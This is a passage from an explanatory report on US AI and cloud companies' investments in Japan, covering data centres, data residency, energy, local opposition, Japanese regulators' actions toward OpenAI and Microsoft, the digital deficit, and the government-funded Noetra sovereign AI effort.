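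SB Intuitions, SoftBank's AI subsidiary, uses the platform to train Sarashina, its Japanese language model. SoftBank built the platform with government support and also plans to rent it to companies and research institutions in Japan (SoftBank, 2025). In May 2026 SoftBank said it would open its own GPU cloud in October. Azure customers would compete with SB Intuitions and SoftBank's other customers for a small pool of processors.

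SoftBank's arrangement with Oracle is further along. Under Oracle's Alloy product, partners can run Oracle's cloud software in their own data centres and sell the service under their own names. SoftBank's version opened in eastern Japan in April 2026, and SoftBank (2026) said it would offer Sarashina there from June. A second site, in western Japan, was due in October, according to TelecomTV's *SoftBank Corp accelerates Japan's AI and sovereign cloud future with Oracle Alloy*.

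### What data residency protects against

Microsoft and Oracle both present these services as a way to meet Japanese requirements on where data goes. Under data residency, a provider guarantees that it will store and process data inside a given country, so a hospital or ministry can use a cloud service even if its rules forbid sending records abroad. Keeping the data in Japan also puts the machines within reach of Japanese courts and inspectors, and means foreign police can't simply seize them.

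Storing data in Japan does not exempt an American provider from American law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid legal order can require a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data that it possesses or controls, even if the data is stored abroad. Microsoft could challenge such an order in court, but the data's location would not in itself be a reason to refuse.

Encryption reduces the risk if the customer alone holds the keys, because the provider can then hand over only scrambled data. This works well for stored files but is harder with AI, since a model normally has to process text in readable form, at least briefly. Some newer processors can keep data encrypted everywhere except inside the chip, but the customer then has to trust the chip's design.

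Running the work on Japanese companies' machines could reduce Microsoft's control of the data, and therefore what a US court could demand from it, but how much depends on the technical design. If Microsoft's engineers could copy a customer's data from Sakura's GPUs using Azure's management tools, a court might well decide that Microsoft controls the data. In its announcement, Microsoft promises data residency but doesn't discuss orders from US authorities. A customer who wanted to avoid this uncertainty could rent GPUs directly from Sakura, without Azure's software.

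Residency also doesn't guarantee that a service will stay available. The June 2026 directive cut Japanese users off from Claude Fable 5 because of their nationality, and keeping their data in Osaka would not have prevented that. Microsoft sells a version of its Azure Local software that runs on a customer's own computers and can keep working when completely cut off from the public cloud, though the customer would still need Microsoft for updates in the long run.

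### Finding a site and connecting it to the grid

Talks have reportedly been held about a data centre in Osaka for Anthropic with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts, about 250 times the power of the first stage of SoftBank's platform. It would cost up to 1 trillion yen and begin partial operation in 2028. The talks do not seem to have led to a signed contract yet.

Another project is almost the same in size and cost. Telecompaper's *Mubadala considers JPY 1 trillion investment in new Akita AI data centre*, citing a Bloomberg report based on one unnamed source, says that Abu Dhabi's state investment fund may lead a 500-megawatt project in Akita, in northern Japan. It would cost up to 1 trillion yen (6.3 billion dollars) and could become the country's largest data centre. Both projects work out at 2 billion yen (about 12.6 million dollars) per megawatt, which is close to the usual cost of a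 building with its power and cooling equipment. The figures therefore probably leave out most of the AI processors, which would cost more than the site itself.

Suitable land is scarce because about 80% of Japan is mountainous. About 90% of the country's data centres are in the greater Tokyo and Osaka areas, according to *Opposition to data centers grows in cramped urban Japan*, an AFP report in Japan Today. Financial trading, streaming and games benefit from nearby computers because they need fast responses. Much AI work can run farther away, because training a model can take weeks, and a user who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer won't notice the extra hundredths of a second it takes to reach Akita.

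Once a developer has land, it has to apply to the regional grid company for a connection. The grid company checks whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load. If they can't, it has to strengthen them first, which can mean buying land for new lines and waiting for large transformers. In the busiest areas around Tokyo, this can take several years, longer than constructing the data center. Surplus power from western Japan can meet only part of the need, because the grid there runs at 60 hertz and eastern Japan's runs at 50, and the converter stations that link them have limited capacity.

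JERA, Japan's largest power generator, has held talks about placing data centres beside its power plants. This could shorten the wait, since a power plant already has heavy transmission equipment and usually stands on industrial land by the sea, away from most homes. But JERA's plants run mainly on gas and coal, which fits poorly with the cloud companies' climate targets. A data centre there would also need the wider grid as backup when the plant shuts down for maintenance.

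### Electricity and water

A data centre needs more electricity than its computers use, mainly for cooling. Engineers measure this overhead by dividing the site's total electricity use by the amount that reaches the computing equipment. For AWS's data centres in Tokyo, the ratio fell from 1.32 in 2023 to 1.25 in 2025, while in Osaka it was 1.46. AirTrunk plans 900 megawatts of computing capacity across its new sites. At Tokyo's 2025 ratio, the sites would need about 1,125 megawatts from the grid, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

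The companies have signed contracts for renewable energy, but these are small compared with what a large site would use. AWS's 25 solar and wind projects in Japan should generate more than 320,000 megawatt-hours a year once they are all running, which AWS says is enough for 76,000 households. A 500-megawatt site at full load would use nearly 14 times that amount, or about as much as a million households.

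Google's contracts are also mostly for solar power. Google Cloud announced two agreements totalling 60 megawatts, one of them for a solar farm on the same grid as its Inzai data centre. Data Center Map's *Google Inzai Data Center* also lists a 15-megawatt contract with JERA from August 2025. Solar farms produce nothing at night, so other power plants have to supply the data centre then. Japan is restarting nuclear reactors partly because it expects AI to increase demand for electricity.

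When the outside air is too warm, AWS cools it by evaporating water, which takes less electricity than mechanical refrigeration but can use more water. In Tokyo its water use rose from 0.91 litres per kilowatt-hour in 2024 to 1.22 in 2025, and it withdrew about 736 million litres that year. AWS is paying for forest management in the hills that supply Tokyo's water and expects this to return more than 130 million litres a year.

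### Local consent

Residents of Hino, on the western edge of Tokyo, are fighting a plan by the property developer Mitsui Fudosan to build three large data centre buildings. The developer has cut the height of two of them by a fifth, to 63.5 metres, but they would still block the sun for some neighbours. Yasuo Yamazaki, a campaigner who lives next to the site, told AFP he was most worried about a fire in its huge stock of backup batteries. He also fears noise, heat and an explosion of the fuel stored for the backup generator.

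Mitsui Fudosan has promised a green strip up to 78 metres wide, with trees and a stream. It should reduce the noise and improve the view from the street, but it doesn't address the fuel or the batteries.

Opposition has also reached Inzai, which has at least ten data centres, including Google's. Residents have gone to court to stop another, arguing that it would violate their right to sunlight and ruin the landscape. The cases in Hino and Inzai suggest that resistance is likely to be strongest on the edges of big cities, where the companies most want to build and where data centres compete with homes for flat land. Fewer people live near sites in Akita or beside power plants.

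### How much of the 2024 pledges exists

AWS, Microsoft and Oracle have not published how much of their 2024 pledges they have spent. The two-year period of Microsoft's pledge ended in April 2026. In its announcement that month, Microsoft described the 2.9 billion dollars as an investment it "made" in 2024, which was when it promised the money. The company says it helped 3.4 million people in Japan develop AI skills, against a target of three million, but doesn't say what they learned or how long the courses lasted.

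AWS has at least shown that it is building. In January 2025 it described new data centres under construction as part of the 2.26 trillion yen plan, including one in Japan where the builder Obayashi had used low-carbon concrete in the foundations. If AWS is spending at an even pace, it should have invested about 1.8 trillion yen by the end of 2026, but its 2026 fact sheet gives only the total for 2027.

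Oracle's pledge covers the longest period, and Oracle has shown the least progress publicly. If it spends the 8 billion dollars evenly, it will have spent about 2.1 billion by December 2026. SoftBank's Alloy service is operating, but it runs in SoftBank's data centres, and neither company has said how much of the cost counts towards Oracle's pledge.

Google's older programme is the easiest to check because Google named a building in it, the Inzai data centre. The centre opened in March 2023, about 21 months before the investment period ended.

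### Trump's threat to tax data centres abroad

On 20 November 2026, President Trump said American technology companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built AI data centres in other countries. He gave no details and had not yet told his own officials, according to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026), an Associated Press report from the White House news conference. Mollman's *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (2026) reports that he said his administration would not allow a proposed data centre in Finland. He argued that China would otherwise "take all of them". Neither report mentions a Japanese project.

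It is hard to say how seriously Japan should take this. A new tax would normally need an act of Congress, and Trump's opponents, the Democrats, had just won control of Congress in the midterm elections. But the administration can pressure companies in other ways, as it did with Anthropic in June, and a company that needs the administration's goodwill might delay a foreign project even without a new law.

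The pledges with the longest to run are the most exposed to Trump's threatened tax on new data centres. AWS has about a year left and has probably spent most of the money it pledged, while Microsoft's plan runs to 2029 and Oracle's to 2034. The effect would also depend on what counts as building. Microsoft might avoid the tax by using SoftBank's and Sakura's processors, or by renting space from a company such as AirTrunk, which announced its Japanese expansion after Trump made the threat.

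## How Japan's government and regulators received the companies

Three Japanese prime ministers have met leaders of American AI companies. Fumio Kishida received OpenAI's Sam Altman in April 2023, when Altman announced a plan to expand in Japan, according to Reuters. His successor, Shigeru Ishiba, met Altman and SoftBank's Masayoshi Son in February 2025, on the day the two men announced their joint venture. Sanae Takaichi met Anthropic's Dario Amodei in October 2025 and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, on 3 April 2026.

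The heads of SoftBank Corp. and Sakura Internet, two companies that may supply Azure customers with processors, attended the meeting with Smith, according to the AFP report on Black Belt News Network (2026). A vice minister from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which funds domestic AI development, also attended. The government was welcoming foreign money and promoting Japanese suppliers at the same meeting.

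### Why the government wanted them

A shortage of workers was one reason for the welcome. Japan's working-age population has been shrinking since the 1990s. On the day of Altman's 2023 visit, the government's chief spokesman, Hirokazu Matsuno, said that ministries might use tools like ChatGPT to reduce officials' workload if they could resolve concerns about data leaks.

Japan has also been slow to take up AI. In a survey for the communications ministry's 2025 white paper, about 27% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 69% in the United States and 81% in China.

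Economic security also mattered. AsiaOne's *Japan could end up an 'AI colony' if it falls behind* (2026) links the courting of Microsoft and OpenAI to Japan's security ties with the United States. Finance Minister Katayama's talks with the US Treasury about Claude Mythos are consistent with that link. Microsoft's April offer also suited these concerns, since it included training a million engineers with NTT and NEC and working more closely with government agencies on cybersecurity.

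### The privacy warning to OpenAI

Less than two months after Altman's first visit, Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, sent OpenAI a warning. It was the first official guidance to a generative AI company in Japan, according to the Policy Research Institute's *The first administrative guidance to generative AI platform* (2023).

Under Japanese law, a business normally needs a person's consent before it collects sensitive data such as a medical history or criminal record. Language models are trained on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, which contains such details about people who haven't agreed to their use.

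The commission set out its demands in *生成AIサービスの利用に関する注意喚起等について* (2023). OpenAI was to keep sensitive data out of the material it collected and remove as much as possible of any that remained. If it still found any, it had to delete or anonymise it before turning the material into a training set. It had to stop collecting such data from a particular website if a person or the commission asked, unless it had a good reason to refuse. It also had to tell both users and non-users, in Japanese, what it used personal data for.

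The commission issued guidance, the mildest measure it can take. It can also issue formal orders, and breaking one is a crime, but The Japan Times (2023) reported that it had not confirmed a specific violation. It left open further action and does not appear to have announced any against OpenAI since.

The commission also warned OpenAI's customers that a company may break the law if it types personal data into a chatbot without consent and the provider uses the data for anything except answering. It therefore told businesses and public bodies to check that the provider would not train on the data. The Digital Agency's contracts for Gennai, the government's AI system, prohibit such training. This part of the guidance has probably had more effect, because customers can enforce a contract, while outsiders have no easy way to check what OpenAI removed from its training data.

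### Sora 2 and Japanese animation

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, which made videos with sound from written instructions. Users soon posted clips that looked almost identical to *Dragon Ball*, *Bleach* and *Spirited Away*. On 6 October, the Cabinet Office asked OpenAI to prevent copyright infringement, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025). Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for intellectual property strategy, called anime and manga "irreplaceable treasures", Engadget reported in *Japan asks OpenAI not to infringe on 'irreplaceable' manga and anime content*.

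The government had no legal basis for forcing OpenAI to comply, according to heise online's *Japan admonishes OpenAI for copyright infringement in AI-generated anime videos*. The Decoder's *Japan warns OpenAI over Sora 2* reported that Akihisa Shiozaki, a lawyer and ruling-party politician, suggested using Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act. Article 16 would let officials investigate, but the act sets no fines. Altman had already promised improvements on 4 October but gave no details, and OpenAI kept its opt-out system, which required rights holders to ask OpenAI to leave their works out.

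Japan's copyright law is binding, but it gives studios less protection against AI training than they would like. Since 2019 it has let developers copy works without permission for data analysis, including AI training. The exception does not apply if the developer also intends people to enjoy the works, or if the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. An AI-generated video can still infringe copyright if it closely resembles a protected work and is based on it, but copyright does not protect a general drawing style.

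The Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA), an anti-piracy group for Japan's content industry, challenged both the videos and the training. In a letter to OpenAI on 27 October, CODA (2025) argued that when a model's output reproduces particular works, the copying during training may itself be an infringement. It asked the company not to train on its members' works without permission and to respond sincerely to their complaints. It also rejected the opt-out system, because Japanese law generally requires permission beforehand and a company can't escape liability by dealing with objections later.

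CODA had a stronger argument about the videos than about the training, for which OpenAI could have relied on the 2019 exception. Neither side appears to have taken the question to a Japanese court.

On 27 March 2026, OpenAI told CODA that it was ending Sora 2, including the app and the API. CODA's *Receipt of Report from OpenAI Regarding the Termination of the “Sora2” Service* (2026) calls the decision a "milestone" in the group's efforts but does not give OpenAI's reason. OpenAI was dropping the whole product, so Japanese pressure was probably at most one of several reasons. Other companies still offer similar tools, and CODA planned to investigate them for METI from fiscal 2026.

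### Microsoft's software licences

The Japan Fair Trade Commission, the competition regulator, has stronger powers. It inspected Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary on 25 February 2026, and a Microsoft spokesperson told AFP that the company was cooperating fully, according to Arab News' *Microsoft Japan probed over alleged anti-trust violation* (2026). On 4 March the commission announced its investigation and asked other companies for information.

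The Japan Fair Trade Commission suspects Microsoft of using the licences for its other software, including Windows Server, Microsoft 365 and the database program SQL Server, to steer customers towards Azure. Microsoft may have restricted the use of these products on competing clouds or made it more expensive, according to GRC Report's *Japan Opens Antitrust Investigation Into Microsoft Over Cloud Licensing Practices*. Jiji Press' *Microsoft Japan Raided for Alleged Biz Obstruction* adds that Microsoft Japan allegedly told corporate customers that using other clouds would cause problems.

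Software prices could protect a cloud business from competition. In an invented example, a company can rent a computer for 100,000 yen a month from either Azure or a competitor, but the Microsoft software it needs costs 20,000 yen on Azure and 50,000 yen elsewhere. The competitor would have to cut its rental price by 30% to match Azure's total. Sakura Internet, Microsoft's prospective partner, runs a competing cloud.

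The commission had already published a report on the cloud market in June 2022. It found that AWS, Microsoft and Google were gaining market share, according to its submission to the OECD. MLex's *Japan Microsoft probe follows cloud concerns identified in 2022 JFTC report* describes the new case as a shift from studying competition problems to enforcement.

As of March, the commission had not decided whether Microsoft broke the law, and it does not seem to have announced a result since. It can order a company to change its terms, as it did with Google in April 2025 over how Google promoted its apps on Android phones. That order came about 18 months after the commission announced its investigation of Google. At the same pace, a decision on Microsoft would come around September 2027.

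On 18 November 2026 the communications ministry also expanded its regular competition reviews to include cloud services supplied to telecoms operators, according to Telecompaper's *Japan expands competition review to include cloud and NTT safeguards*.

Takaichi still received Smith five weeks after the inspection. The Fair Trade Commission works independently of the cabinet, so its investigation is weak evidence of her view of Microsoft.

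### The digital deficit

Even if the commission makes it easier to leave Azure, most of the large alternatives are American. Economists measure the cost of Japan's dependence on foreign suppliers as the digital deficit, which is how much more the country pays abroad for digital services than it earns from them. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the government's preliminary figure for 2024 was a record 6.65 trillion yen, more than three times the 2014 figure.

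*国際収支統計が映す近年の日本経済の特徴* (Kugo 2026), from the Institute for International Monetary Affairs in Tokyo, uses finance ministry and central bank data to estimate the deficit at 6.7 trillion yen in 2025, or about 1% of GDP. It finds that the deficit was slightly smaller than in 2024, so its figure and the government's earlier one are not evidence that the deficit grew.

The statistics don't show how much of this money goes to AI companies. Consulting and related services account for 2.5 trillion yen of Kugo's total. Telecoms, computer and information services, which include cloud services, account for another 2.4 trillion, and copyright fees and other items make up the rest. Japan earned 2.2 trillion yen in the telecoms and computer category, so it must have paid about 4.6 trillion. Those earnings are growing, which is one reason the deficit has stopped widening.

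A digital deficit is not harmful in itself. A company that buys foreign software is better off if the software saves more than it costs. Japan also had a travel surplus of 6.67 trillion yen in 2025 (METI white paper, 2026), which almost exactly offsets the digital deficit.

The greater concern is that Japanese customers may find it hard to stop buying foreign services. According to a Cabinet Office paper, there are signs that the volume of imported services changes less than that of imported goods when exchange rates change prices in yen. When the yen falls, Japanese buyers mostly keep buying the services and pay more.

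Building data centres in Japan only partly solves this. Wages and electricity payments stay in the country, but much of the money for processors and software still goes abroad. Kugo found that imports of goods for AI investment were already rising in 2025.

Dependence also carries the more ordinary risk of outages. On 13 November 2026, a large Microsoft outage affected the Japanese government, according to *Japan Govt Hit by Microsoft Massive Outage* (2026).

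### The "AI colony" warning

Digital Minister Hisashi Matsumoto gave the best-known warning about dependence on 5 June 2026, when he said Japan had to press ahead with AI development "or we'll end up becoming an 'AI colony'". The June directive came a week later.

Matsumoto's remarks seemed prophetic only because of their timing. He was defending a bill that would let AI developers train models on personal data, including medical and criminal records, without people's consent. Three years earlier, the privacy regulator had told OpenAI to avoid this kind of data. The lower house had passed the bill the previous week, and the upper house was debating it. Some opposition parties worried about data leaks.

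Matsumoto had reason to worry about Japan's position. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Japan risks becoming an ‘AI colony’, its digital minister warns* that, by the government's own assessment, Japan trails other advanced economies and even some smaller ones in AI development, and the gap has widened each year.

The bill may not close the gap. Medical records could help Japanese developers build better tools for hospitals, but replacing a model like Claude would also take a great deal of computing power and money. If the new rules apply to all developers, American companies could benefit too. Matsumoto's own agency was relying on American models for Gennai at the time.

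### Noetra

The government's main response is sovereign AI, meaning models and computing capacity that a country can keep using without another country's permission. On 30 June 2026, the day the US lifted its controls on Claude, METI said it had chosen a group led by SoftBank, whose new company is called Noetra, to develop a domestic model. METI can hardly have organised the programme in the 18 days since the US directive, so the policy must predate it.

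*Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026) reports that Noetra can receive up to 1 trillion yen (about 6.2 billion dollars) over five years. Noetra gets 387.3 billion yen in fiscal 2026, and later payments depend on its progress. If it receives the full amount, the remaining four years will average about 153 billion yen each. The large first payment would make sense if Noetra has to buy its processors before it can train anything.

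Noetra's core members are SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda, and it will work with AIST, a national research institute, according to News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*. They aim to build "physical AI", which lets robots and other machines operate on their own. Japan may have a better chance here than with chatbots. American companies have already trained on most of the public web, but detailed records of how factory machines and cars behave usually belong to the companies that make or use them.

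Noetra would still depend on foreign hardware. In July, yam News (2026), a Taiwanese news site, carried headlines about 44 Japanese companies joining the alliance and working with the American chipmaker Nvidia on computing capacity. The US government could restrict sales of new chips. But Noetra could keep running a finished model on processors it already had, whereas Anthropic could switch off Claude from the United States.

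SoftBank is in an awkward position because it leads Japan's attempt to rely less on foreign AI while also partnering with OpenAI and Microsoft. SoftBank Group's planned spending on OpenAI's products would come to $15 billion over five years, more than twice the maximum METI would give Noetra. SoftBank's experience with American AI could help Noetra, but it has little reason to build something that would replace OpenAI's products. NEC, which partners with Anthropic, is in a similar position.

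METI's money is part of a wider investment push. The Nikkei newspaper reported in June, without naming a source, that the government was planning 370 trillion yen of public and private investment by 2040 across 17 sectors, including AI and chips, according to Japan Herald's *Japan plans major AI, chip and space investment push*.

Japan is also looking for other partners. In July the government said it was setting up talks on AI with allies and developing countries, yam News reported. It wants to develop and use AI with them, rely less on the United States and China, and help Japanese companies sell abroad.

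Sakana AI, a Tokyo startup, has tried a cheaper approach. In late June, while Fable 5 was unavailable, it launched Fugu, which coordinates several existing models instead of relying on a new one of its own. Fugu matched Fable 5 on benchmarks, according to *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026). Such a system can switch to another model if a supplier drops out, but it offers less protection if the best models all come from the same country.

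### Foreign models, domestic models or both

OpenAI's 2025 economic blueprint argues for adopting AI quickly and widely. Foreign models are the fastest way to do that because they are already on sale. OpenAI would profit from this, but Katayama would not, and she followed similar logic when she sought access to Mythos instead of waiting for a Japanese equivalent. The June 2026 directive is the obvious counterargument, because a hospital or factory that used such a model every day could have been in serious trouble without it.

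Matsumoto's "AI colony" warning is the case for building a domestic model, but such a model could cost a great deal and still be worse than the foreign ones. If ministries had to use it, they would do worse work every day to avoid an occasional interruption. Noetra partly avoids this problem by concentrating on machines, where it doesn't have to match Claude at everything, but a model for controlling robots would not help a bank find flaws in its software.

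*Japan's Digital Deficit Raises Sovereignty Concerns*, an article on Nippon.com, recommends funding research in selected areas while using existing services to digitise faster. This seems the most sensible course after June 2026, since Japan can't yet replace the best American models and can't count on always having access to them. The main objection is that Japan would have to pay for two sets of systems, and a backup is only useful if people know how to use it.

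The Digital Agency's trial of Japanese models in Gennai is a small-scale version of this. If nearly all officials stay with Claude when given a choice, the Japanese models will be of limited use as a backup.
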